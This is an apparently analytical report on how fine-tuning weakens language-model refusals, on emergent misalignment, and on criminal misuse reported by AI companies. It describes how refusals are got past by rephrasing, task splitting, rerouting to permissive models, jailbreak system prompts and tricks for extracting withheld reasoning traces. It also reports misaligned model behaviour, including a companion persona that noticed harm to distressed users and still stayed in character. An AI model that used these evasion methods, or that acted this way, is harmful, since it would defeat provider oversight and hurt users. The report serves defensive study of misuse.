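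A second explanation is that some harmless examples resemble harmful ones. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), He and colleagues (2024) selected harmless examples that produced activations or weight changes similar to those of harmful examples, and training on them weakened safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that many of the most damaging examples contained lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. This may be because a recipe and instructions for making a weapon can have much the same layout.

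The evidence on maths data is inconsistent, though. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites an experiment in which school maths problems compromised Llama 2's safeguards. But when Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 1,000 such problems, its harmful score was only 2.05%.

An experiment in the same 2025 paper helps connect the two explanations. The researchers kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones the model itself had written. Training on its own answers did far less damage, so training alone isn't enough to cause most of the erosion. The erosion seems to depend on how the new answers differ from those the model would have given, which is also what DataShield's score measures.

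The third explanation is that safety training is easy to overwrite. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several versions of this idea. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights. The paper also describes an "elasticity" effect, in which further training lets the model revert towards the behaviour it learned from its much larger original training.

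Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that training a model on only 100 harmless examples could make its refusals collapse, while its general ability declined mildly. A few safety examples restored the refusals. The researchers conclude that training disrupts the route from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it, but leaves the recognition intact.

Chhabra and colleagues' results also fit this account. They added the original model's refusal direction back into the weights of the finance version of Gemma 2, with no further training. The share of harmful financial requests it answered fell from 71.8% to 7.0%. Such a small correction would be unlikely to work if the model could no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

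### Flawed data and emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*. The training data was flawed because each example taught the model to give users a program with a security hole. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* therefore places the experiment between harmful and harmless training, although researchers often discuss it alongside accidental erosion of safeguards.

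The distinction matters to a provider because a code scanner could in principle find the security holes before training starts, whereas Alpaca contains no comparable fault. The resulting behaviour also differs, since a model with eroded safeguards complies with a harmful request, while a misaligned one may give a harmful answer to an innocent question.

An honest customer could still cause emergent misalignment. For example, a software company might train a model on years of its own code without knowing how many security flaws it contains. *Safety Offset Learning* also cites work by Cloud and colleagues (2025), in which models acquired behavioural traits from seemingly unrelated training data. Such data would be even harder to catch by reading the training file.

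Not every flaw has such broad effects. Paramkusham made a second version of each specialist dataset in which about 60% of the examples contained misleading statements, and some had wrong labels. Models trained on these versions were no more likely overall to answer harmful requests than models trained on the clean data. But most of the altered examples still had the right answer, so unlike the insecure code, they didn't teach the model to harm anyone.

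### Why the estimates differ

Some of the variation comes from the test rather than the model. Zhang and colleagues sent the same fine-tuned Llama 3.1 three standard sets of harmful requests, and it answered 61.8% of one, 47.5% of another and 34.5% of the third. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning gave answers with the worst harmfulness rating to 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5% of the same requests, depending on the system prompt.

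The method of judging answers can distort a result even more. Paramkusham's software looked for phrases such as "I can't", typed with a straight apostrophe. After legal training, Llama 3.2 often used a curly one in its refusals, so the software counted them as harmful answers. The first version of the paper reported a collapse in safety, with a harmful-answer rate of about 70%. The corrected figure is 10.2%.

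Automatic judges can also mistake a useless answer for a harmful one. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* gives the example of a user who asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner. One trained model replied with a vague prediction about the economy, and the judge marked the request as fulfilled.

Qi and colleagues found that safeguards generally weakened more with a higher *learning rate*, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and with smaller batches of examples per update. Chance also affected results in the 2025 study, where harmfulness scores for one version of Llama 3.2 ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 when only the random seed changed.

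The effect of adding data isn't predictable either. Llama 3.1's safeguards weakened more with 10,000 Alpaca examples than with 1,000 random ones, as one might expect, but Llama 3's weakened less. A provider therefore can't use any of these percentages as an estimate for its own customers. The direction of the effect is more predictable than its size, though GPT-4o-mini didn't follow the usual direction.

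### From weaker refusals to harm

A weakened refusal does no harm until someone makes a request that the model should have refused. The expected number of extra harmful answers per day is

*N* · *h* · Δ*c*,

where *N* is the number of requests per day, *h* is the share that are harmful, and Δ*c* is the rise in the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the garden shop's chatbot gets 2,000 requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. Training has raised the model's compliance by 20 percentage points. Then

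2,000 × 0.0001 × 0.20 = 0.04,

or one extra harmful answer every 25 days. A general-purpose chatbot with a million requests a day, 1% of them harmful, would give 2,000 extra harmful answers a day after exactly the same erosion. If the shop uses the model only to sort tickets internally and nobody can put questions to it, the number is practically zero.

The calculation treats *h* as fixed, but *h* could rise sharply if people learned that the shop's chatbot would answer anything, as happens in the story about Alice and Bob. On the other hand, the provider's filters may stop some of the answers, and many of those that get through will help no more than a search engine or an uncensored model would.

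The formula also leaves out harm that can occur without a harmful request. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version trained on medical text. The medical version did worse on every safety measure, including handling of contradictions and demographic bias. Paramkusham found that medical training reduced Gemma 2's score on a test of truthfulness from 0.531 to 0.462. Either problem could leave a doctor with an ordinary question worse off. This may concern a hospital more than whether the model will explain how to smuggle drugs.

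### Cases from real products

The closest match to the laboratory results is a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*. A developer had run every prompt in a dataset through OpenAI's moderation tool before training, but the trained model still produced discriminatory or violent language in about 1–2% of its outputs. The developer was also screening users' requests and the model's answers, so the abusive text shouldn't have reached anyone.

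The model may have been reproducing abusive material from its training data rather than losing its safeguards by accident, since the developer suspected that the moderation tool had missed such material. The post mentions screening the prompts but not specifically the replies, which are what training teaches a model to produce. It also gives no rate for the model before training. Still, the case shows that a customer can take reasonable precautions and end up with a model that misbehaves.

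AI Dungeon is a better-known but even less certain example. According to *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021), the Utah startup Latitude launched this text adventure game in December 2019. Players typed what their characters did, and a model from OpenAI continued the story. In 2020 OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3, a more powerful commercial model.

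Early in 2021, Latitude learned that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, OpenAI then prohibited such content and let Latitude choose between building its own filters very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which Latitude considered too restrictive for an adventure game. Latitude admits that it was unprepared and that its decisions hurt many players.

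Accounts of the case mostly blame the players. Futurism, summarizing Simonite's report, describes players who used the game to role-play abuse. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 402* attributes the stories to players who "manipulated" the game. Critics of Latitude have alleged that the stories it used to train its models already contained sexual violence. If so, the company's data wasn't harmless, and the game may have generated such material for players who hadn't asked for it.

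Neither version of events shows customization eroding a model's refusals. The GPT-3 of 2020 was a plain text predictor without the safety training later models received, so it had few refusals to lose. AI Dungeon is better evidence that a customized product can attract harmful requests, and that its owner may learn of them only after players publish the results.

Chhabra and colleagues' test of published specialist models is the closest thing to field evidence for 2024 to 2026. They found weak refusals in models that anyone can download, but didn't identify anyone who had misused one. Zhang, Chhabra and Paramkusham all justify their concern by citing earlier experiments, not an incident at a real business.

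Such a short record is poor evidence that these failures are rare. A person who asks a shop's chatbot for help with a crime, and gets it, has no reason to report it. The shop is unlikely to look for the problem, since it tests how well the model sells garden tools. If the shop found a harmful answer, it would have to give the original model the same request to learn whether customization caused it.

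Customers also have a reason to keep quiet. The developer on the forum worried that the abusive outputs would put the account at risk. When a provider finds a weakened model in its own tests before release, it tells the customer privately, and outsiders learn of it only if the customer posts about it.

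## What AI companies report about the people they ban

Deliberate abusers are better documented than honest customers who weaken a model's safeguards by accident, because AI companies investigate the abusers, close their accounts and publish some of the cases. OpenAI has done this since February 2024, and its October update, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), reports a total of more than 40 networks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from dating fraud to missile guidance.

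Investigators at these companies can learn things that a laboratory attack can't reveal, such as what an abuser wanted, how they organized the work and what they tried after the model refused. But the investigators see only what happens on their own platform. Once a scam message or a piece of code leaves it, they have to rely on other companies, public sources and the abuser's own account of how well it worked.

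### Who the companies caught

Besides those two reports, the table draws on OpenAI's June 2025 report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, and its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*. The table covers a selection of cases, and the companies' own assessments are the only source for most of the actors and aims.

| Actor | Aim | Product used | Trained or altered a model? | Reported by |
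|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with invented identities | Get remote IT jobs | ChatGPT | None described | OpenAI, June 2025 |
| Russian-speaking malware developer | Steal passwords and login sessions | ChatGPT | None described | OpenAI, June 2025 |
| Philippine marketing company | Make President Marcos look popular | ChatGPT | None described | OpenAI, June 2025 |
| Scam networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria | Sell fake investments | ChatGPT | None described | OpenAI, October 2025 |
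| Romance scammers, probably in Cambodia | Extract payments from Indonesian men | ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | No, they gave a chatbot instructions | OpenAI, February 2026 |
| User linked to Chinese police | Harass dissidents | ChatGPT, alongside open-weight models | None described | OpenAI, February 2026 |
| Chinese app studio | Charge people to chat with fake dates | Claude and other companies' models | No, it used instructions | Anthropic |
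| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Discredit the Muslim Brotherhood and UN critics | Claude | No, they used instructions | Anthropic |
| Media staff of an exiled Iranian opposition group | Influence people inside Iran | Claude | No, they used instructions | Anthropic |
| Surveillance vendor | Profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Claude | Prepared data for its own classifier | Anthropic |
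| Russian freelancers | Build a swarm of attack drones | Claude Code | Trained their own image classifier | Anthropic |
| Seven Chinese AI companies | Copy Claude's abilities | Claude | Collected Claude's output to train their own models | Anthropic |

No company describes anyone in these cases using a provider's training service to remove a model's refusals, which is the standard scenario in the laboratory papers. OpenAI's reports of October 2025 and February 2026 contain no such case. The people in the table who did train models controlled those models themselves.

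Many of the others wanted ordinary office help. OpenAI found a scam centre, very likely in Myanmar, that used ChatGPT to write announcements, manage accounts and assign desks and dormitory places. The scammers mostly asked for help with simple tasks such as translation. OpenAI's February report also describes workers in Cambodia who gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Scammers don't particularly need a model without refusals to put a message into good Indonesian.

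### Customization by instruction in practice

Several operations did customize a model, but with written instructions. The busiest was a network of more than 20 dating apps that a China-based studio ran for users in the United States. The apps advertised their members as human, but Claude played about three-quarters of them. The studio hired people for the video calls that Claude couldn't make, and users paid for credits to keep chatting. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 people talking to them and about 2.36 million messages, or roughly two a second.

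The studio's standing prompt told the personas never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos and to take each conversation through fixed stages. Anthropic says the prompt resembled that of an ordinary roleplay or companion app. The fraud was in how the studio advertised and charged for the service, which no single conversation showed. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its replies.

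An honest companion app could send much the same prompt, just as an honest customer and a malicious one could upload the same training file. To tell them apart, a provider has to look at how each customer operates. The studio's prompt was far less incriminating than its other conduct. The studio got its access through resellers, spread that access over throwaway organizations and designed its apps to hide features from app-store reviewers.

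In another case, an operator whom Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates set up a persona called "Deadshot". A master "doctrine file" repeated the persona's mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide in hundreds of sessions. The operator used the persona while running about 300 fake influencer accounts, ghost-writing testimony for the UN Human Rights Council and compiling files on 18 members of the European Parliament. Like the garden shop's standing prompt, the doctrine file meant that the operator didn't have to explain the job again in each session.

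Staff of media outlets belonging to the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, used instructions to make a shared AI agent impersonate a real activist. They had the agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, told it in Persian that it was now him, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware of the impersonation. The agent also kept memory files with banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, so it could keep producing material without someone directing each session.

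A customer might train a model to copy a person's style. The 8,400 posts would have been more than enough to train on, but these operators gave them to the agent to read instead. Their choice fits OpenAI's stated reason for closing its training service.

Government offices used instructions in a more bureaucratic way. A local state security bureau in China wrote a manual for its staff, with a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. A contractor probably working for the Chinese government gave Claude rules of vocabulary, such as changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities". An Iranian actor used Claude's custom "skills", which are reusable sets of instructions, to imitate the voices of three writers. (Anthropic calls this voice cloning, but as Claude writes text, it probably means their prose.)

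Instructions alone may reveal little about an operator's purpose. In one case from Kenya, an operator used a template to produce batches of 50 posts that looked like spontaneous public support for a minister, and used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops.

### Getting past refusals without training

Instructions do not remove Claude's trained refusals. These operators ran into these refusals and usually rephrased the request. A company selling election manipulation in Malaysia negotiated milder wording after a refusal and kept building. A user whom Anthropic links to a Chinese police academy asked again and got guidance that named ten private citizens for official "control".

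Others divided their work into smaller parts. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split a job into small web-development tasks. A group designing missiles in northern Yemen also spread its work over many sessions, so that no single session revealed its purpose. Anthropic blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

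Users can also take a refused request to another model. One platform for life scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve did this automatically. Its developers wrote a test that failed if a sensitive biology prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. In October 2025 ChatGPT refused to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later, according to OpenAI, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports also mentioned open-weight models running on local machines.

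Qi and colleagues' training attack was cheap, but rephrasing a request is free and creates no training file for a provider to inspect. Most of the abusers in these reports therefore had little reason to train a model to stop refusing.

In another case, a researcher in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher intended harm, but its biology filters confined the work to two weak models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, for several weeks and thousands of messages. The researcher had a strong reason to want a better model without safeguards, but customizing a model through training would not have removed this obstacle, because the filters run separately from the model's weights. Training away refusals helps most when they are the only barrier, and the cases above suggest that rephrasing often gets past them anyway.

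### Classifiers and other models that abusers built themselves

Some banned customers wanted a hosted model to help them build a different one. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it believes worked for, or on behalf of, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The operator gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating.

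S2T's project also included its own classifier for tracking hashtags and a *synthetic training corpus*, a set of invented examples for a classifier to learn from. In its list of evidence, Anthropic describes invented social media handles in that corpus and says it doesn't believe anyone used them operationally. In its main description of the case, Anthropic mentions more than 255 invented profiles and suggests that S2T was stockpiling them as fake accounts. Both could be true, since the same invented posts could train a classifier and later fill out a fake profile. Anthropic stopped the project at the pilot stage, so it is hard to know which use mattered more.

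The Russian drone builders had Claude Code write and test their software. They rented a graphics processor, collected combat footage from Ukraine and trained an image classifier to sort targets into "enemy" and "friendly". They also planned to put a small language model on each drone to choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. Anthropic saw them load code onto real circuit boards but does not describe any strike.

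In Mali, a consultant used Claude to write much of a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers all three national mobile operators, with about 25 million SIM cards, and can generate a dossier on any phone number using language models that run on the service's own premises. Anthropic's ban on the consultant ended the programming help, but the finished platform kept running.

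OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes similar requests from banned accounts, probably from China, that asked ChatGPT for help designing systems to monitor social media. In projects like these, people use the hosted model to write code or produce labelled data. They don't use a provider's training service, so the service's data screen and tests of finished models don't apply.

### Distillation

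The same is true of distillation, the largest training abuse in these reports. A developer trains a weaker "student" model on the replies of a stronger "teacher" model, which is legitimate when the teacher's owner agrees. Anthropic calls it illicit when someone does it covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale.

Training the student works like customization by training, with the teacher's replies as the examples. The copier needs only prompts and replies, which anyone with ordinary access can collect, and not the teacher's weights. It then trains the student on its own computers. Distillation therefore abuses training without needing a training service, and a provider can stop it only by controlling who gets access and what they can extract.

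Copiers particularly want the *reasoning trace*, the working a model writes before its final answer, because it gives the model being trained the steps as well as the result. Anthropic withholds the raw trace and sends a coded reference with the answer, which its system can use to find the trace later in the conversation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into full text. Alibaba used a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning between tags before answering. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different method, then used the successful ones at a larger scale.

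The table shows the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to five companies. The periods differ, so the last column gives a rough daily average, treating May to July as 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
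| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also names SenseTime, which it says bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax, which it says ran a reselling service through a shell company. It gives no totals for either.

These numbers aren't the sizes of training sets. Zhipu used Claude largely to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi replayed its customers' past sessions through Claude to produce training data.

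The companies' customers were therefore among the victims. One DeepSeek user was working with data from a Russian defence agency, and the relayed requests exposed live passwords for a government database. A Moonshot user, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of one man and unwittingly sent it to an American company. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot had told its customers this could happen.

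Getting this much access took thousands of false accounts. Alibaba's first pool had nearly 5,000, with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Moonshot's requests came through 5,380 accounts. Among the six adversaries in this report, the distiller most resembles an access thief at the start and a self-hoster afterwards, because the distiller controls the finished student model's weights.

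Anthropic argues that distillation is dangerous as well as unfair. In its own experiments, a student model could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject, while the teacher model's safeguards didn't carry over. The student's owner could add its own safeguards, so the danger depends partly on whether it does. Zhipu, at least, seems to have wanted the hacking skills. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried Claude Fable, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because those two had weaker safeguards.

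Anthropic competes with all of these companies, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its figures. It states the attributions with high confidence but is more tentative about some motives. It suggests, for example, that Xiaomi offered a free trial to collect developers' sessions. Google published its own account of such attacks early in 2026 and found that private companies and researchers were behind them. Both companies describe adversaries who look more like business rivals than criminals.

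Anthropic has responded by summarizing Claude's reasoning, blocking requests that look like extraction and asking suspicious customers to prove their identity. It has also made it harder for new accounts to edit the text that comes before Claude's reasoning in a conversation.

### Two attempts to count

Case studies can't show how common any kind of abuse is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closer, with a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It compares each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. Of these accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, but those accounts scored highest for risk.

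About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. But risk scores did not differ significantly between people who used only the chat window, only the API or only the coding tools. The most dangerous actor in the study, a group that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025, used about as many hacking methods as many medium-risk actors. It stood out because it had connected Claude Code to a set of hacking tools and let the agent carry out long sequences of steps on its own. The group adapted the software around the model, and there was no sign that it had altered the model itself.

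The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of this. Their score adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so it doesn't measure harm done. Somebody who built working malware and never used it can still score well above zero. The catalogue classifies attacks on computers, so whether anyone had customized a model is outside its scope.

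In an earlier count, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used news reports rather than one company's files, and collected about 200 incidents of misuse from between January 2023 and March 2024. Most involved people exploiting easily available features, and few required much technical skill. That agrees with what OpenAI and Anthropic have found since. But news reports are biased toward misuse that journalists can see, such as a fake video of a politician, and nobody outside the provider can see that a scammer's model went through a training job.

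### What silence can prove

If the reports describe no malicious customers of a training service, that could mean there are very few. The strength of this evidence depends first on whether the company had a training service that people could abuse. Anthropic hardly did, since customers can train only one old Claude model, through Amazon, so the absence of such cases from its reports is almost no evidence that they are rare.

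OpenAI's silence is more informative, because it sold customization by training throughout the period in which it reported its first 40 or so networks. Suppose that none of those 40 used the service. Let *p* be the share of all abusive networks that do use it. If the 40 were a random sample, the chance of finding no such network among them would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. The usual upper limit for *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

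(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 7.2%.

The *rule of three*, a statistical shortcut, puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* trials with no cases, which is 7.5% for 40 trials. Even if this sample were random, up to about one abusive network in 14 could therefore have been training models.

The sample isn't random, and this matters much more than its size. Suppose that networks that train models are *r* times as likely as other abusive networks to appear in a published report. Their share of the published cases would then be

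*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

Setting this to 7.5% gives very different limits for *p*:

- If *r* = 5, the limit is 1.6%.
- If *r* = 1, it is 7.5%.
- If *r* = 0.1, it is about 45%.

There are reasons to expect *r* to be high. Anthropic says its cases are not typical, because it chose the most notable and novel ones. If OpenAI chooses similarly, a gang that had trained a private version of GPT-4 for crime would have been an obvious candidate for publication.

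There are also reasons to expect it to be low. When someone uploads ten openly harmful examples and the data screen rejects them, the customer sees an error message, and the provider may never investigate or find a "network" to report. OpenAI's published cases also mostly concern ChatGPT accounts, whereas customers train models through its developer platform. These effects probably outweigh the appeal of a novel story for the open malicious customer, who is the easiest to block automatically. The concealing malicious customer is harder to judge, since one who succeeded would have passed the provider's checks.

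The reported cases also overrepresent careless people. The people behind three Iranian propaganda operations hid their locations with foreign phone numbers and private networks, but named their employers in conversation. The user linked to Chinese police asked an American company to edit reports on secret operations. Someone more discreet would be less likely to get caught and harder to identify afterwards. Some channels also hide content from the provider altogether. The platform that rerouted biology prompts used a service that retained no data, which left Anthropic with less to examine.

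Neither company's case studies include a total to compare them with. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because the records were detailed enough to classify, and describe them only as a subset of the accounts that Anthropic investigated and banned. OpenAI counts networks, which can contain one person or a whole scam centre. Some of the same people also reappear, such as the Russian group behind "Stop News", which OpenAI exposed in 2024 and again in 2025.

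Another problem with using the 7.5% figure to plan defences is that it measures the share of abusers who train models, while a provider deciding how strictly to screen training jobs needs to know what share of its training customers are abusers. These shares can be very different. If three of the 40 networks had trained models, they would make up 7.5% of the networks but only 0.3% of 1,000 customer organizations, and OpenAI had thousands.

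Anthropic's biology cases include a review of 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions. The company found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Searching a defined period is a better method than picking memorable cases because it gives some idea of what proportion of the efforts was worrying.

OpenAI could do something similar for training. Its checks already reject some files and finished models, so it could review every job rejected in a given month and estimate how many of those customers meant to produce something harmful. The estimate would miss anyone who passed the checks, but it would be the first public evidence of how common openly malicious customers are.

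## Criminal chatbots sold as custom models, and stolen access

Criminals sell AI services to each other on hacking forums, on Telegram and sometimes on ordinary websites, and many sellers say they built the model themselves. If they did, AI companies' ban reports would be missing a whole group of malicious model trainers. Investigators have examined a number of these services since 2023. Most of those whose underlying model they could identify used someone else's model, often one from OpenAI, Google or xAI, with an added system prompt.

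### How investigators identify the model

Researchers can start investigating criminal chatbots by buying access to them. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found 14 malicious applications built on language models, which they abbreviate as "Malla". They obtained nine, two as free samples and seven by paying. The websites of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT promised access by email after payment, but it never came. Another seller became suspicious of their questions and refused the sale. Buying a service shows what it can do, but identifying the model behind it takes other evidence.

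Source code and network traffic are good evidence of which model a chatbot uses, because software that calls a hosted model has to specify it. They can also show that a model was customized by training, since a provider normally gives a customer's trained version its own name.

The provider's account records are better evidence still, because the provider can match a criminal service to particular accounts and check whether those accounts ever ran a training job. But outsiders have to rely on what the provider reports, and a provider sees only its own share of a service that draws on several companies.

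Investigators can often get a chatbot to repeat its standing prompt. Lin and colleagues tried this on 143 chatbots whose prompts were already public and succeeded 93% of the time, so a leaked prompt is usually close to the real one. But the prompt is only indirect evidence about the model. If it is a *jailbreak*, meaning text written to get past a model's refusals, the model presumably has refusals, as do most hosted models and many downloadable ones.

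Another option is to identify the model behind a service by a statistical fingerprint of its answers. Lin and colleagues collected 15,114 answers from six candidate models and trained a classifier to tell them apart, with precision and recall of 0.87. The classifier has to pick one of the six, so it gives a wrong answer when the service runs on any other model.

The least reliable way to identify the model behind a chatbot is to ask the chatbot. Its operator may have instructed it to answer falsely, and models sometimes get their own names wrong even without such instructions. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* calls such answers "suggestive, not evidence". That seems right, but several of the findings below depend on them.

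### What the 2023 services ran on

Lin and colleagues identified the model behind seven services.

| Service | Model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| WolfGPT | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | Source code |
| Evil-GPT | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | Source code |
| BadGPT | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Network traffic |
| XXXGPT | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Page on a chatbot-hosting site |
| EscapeGPT | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Network traffic and classifier |
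| DarkGPT | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | The service's own claim and classifier |
| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Download link and classifier |

The paper counts the two Davinci models as "uncensored" because they would answer almost anything, but they were OpenAI's commercial products and customers could reach them only through OpenAI. Of the seven, only FreedomGPT used an uncensored model in the sense used here, an open-weight model that somebody had altered. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired the Davinci models on 4 January 2024, which shows that they depended on OpenAI.

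The researchers also found 198 free malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two sites where anyone can publish a bot by choosing a model and writing a prompt. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models powered 196 of them, and GPT-3.5 alone powered 174. The other two used Pygmalion-13B, a Llama model that its makers had trained for role-play, including sexual role-play. So a few of these products did depend on customization by training, but the criminals only wrote prompts for models that other people had trained and published.

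Buyers got little from the nine services, which produced 50 programs meant to exploit two known software vulnerabilities. Only 22 of the programs compiled, and none worked. Volunteers recognized 78% of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails written before GPT-3.5 existed. More expensive services didn't reliably produce better output. Today's models would do much better, but in 2023 the services may have been less useful to criminals than an ordinary phishing kit.

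### WormGPT and its successors

The original WormGPT was on sale for about two months. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), a report from the security company Cato Networks, traces it to an announcement on Hack Forums in March 2023 and a release that June. It was based on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021, and cost €60 to €100 a month. By August, according to Krebs on Security (2023), its 23-year-old Portuguese creator was adding restrictions because customers kept trying to make ransomware and phishing scams with it. The project closed the day that article appeared.

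Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, to WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses. The last arrived on 12 September, five weeks after the closure. The researchers themselves paid and got nothing, so the revenue doesn't show how many people used the model. They describe WormGPT as fine-tuned, although they never had a copy to examine. It may well have been a trained model, which would make it the best early example of a criminal seller doing the training, but the evidence is weak.

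Other sellers then took over the name WormGPT. Simonovich got access to two Telegram chatbots that used it. A seller called "keanu" advertised one of them in February 2025. Its responses identified its underlying model as xAI's Grok, and its leaked system prompt was a jailbreak for Grok. A few days later, the prompt had changed and now included instructions not to reveal it. Simonovich concludes that the seller was using xAI's commercial service with a custom prompt, and there is no sign that the seller trained the model.

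The other dates from October 2024 and had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members. Its leaked prompt referred to Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the chatbot gave technical details that matched Mixtral's design. Those details are public, so another model could in principle have given them. But a seller has little reason to plant a false name in a prompt that customers aren't supposed to see, so Simonovich's high confidence that the chatbot ran on Mixtral seems fair. He offers no separate evidence for his suggestion that the seller had "likely" also trained the model on illicit data, and the prompt is enough to explain the behaviour he saw.

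### Xanthorox

The chatbot Xanthorox appeared on Telegram in October 2024 and on darknet forums the following February. Its developer said that it used custom-built models on dedicated servers and didn't rely on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It cost $300 a month, or $2,500 a year for a package that included "custom model fine-tuning". *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* describes tests by Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, three researchers at the security company Trend Micro. In the tests, Xanthorox wrote clean, well-commented malicious code, but it couldn't browse the internet and had no information about reasonably recent vulnerabilities. It responded throughout in the persona of a flirtatious woman.

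The leaked prompt contained a jailbreak, and the researchers asked why anyone would need one on a model they owned. The question is reasonable, but the jailbreak isn't conclusive evidence, since a downloaded model may also refuse requests. The researchers also relied on the chatbot's output, which identified it as a Gemini Pro model.

Google told Trend Micro that Xanthorox had been accessing Google's models in violation of the company's policies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) later reported that Xanthorox was "not a custom AI" and ran on several commercial and third-party products, including Gemini. Its developer had connected them with free open-source tools. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to the service.

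It is less clear whether anyone trained a model for Xanthorox, and the question matters more here than for any other product in this market. Sancho and colleagues infer that Xanthorox ran at least partly on a *fine-tuned* Gemini Pro, hosted by Google. If they are right, its developer was a malicious customer of a commercial training service, which is the adversary that the laboratory papers assume but the ban reports don't describe.

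But their evidence is that the chatbot, when asked to summarize its training data, repeatedly described material meant to remove its inhibitions and give it a personality. A model can't retrieve the data it was trained on, though it can read its system prompt. The simplest explanation is that the chatbot was paraphrasing that prompt, which described the same personality and lack of restrictions. Neither of Google's statements mentions training. Google could settle the question, because it knows whether those accounts ever submitted a training job.

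### Kriminal.ai

By the summer of 2026, one seller, Kriminal.ai, was operating openly through an ordinary website that Google indexed, with a free tier and four paid ones at $12.99 to $99 a month. It advertised itself on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API."

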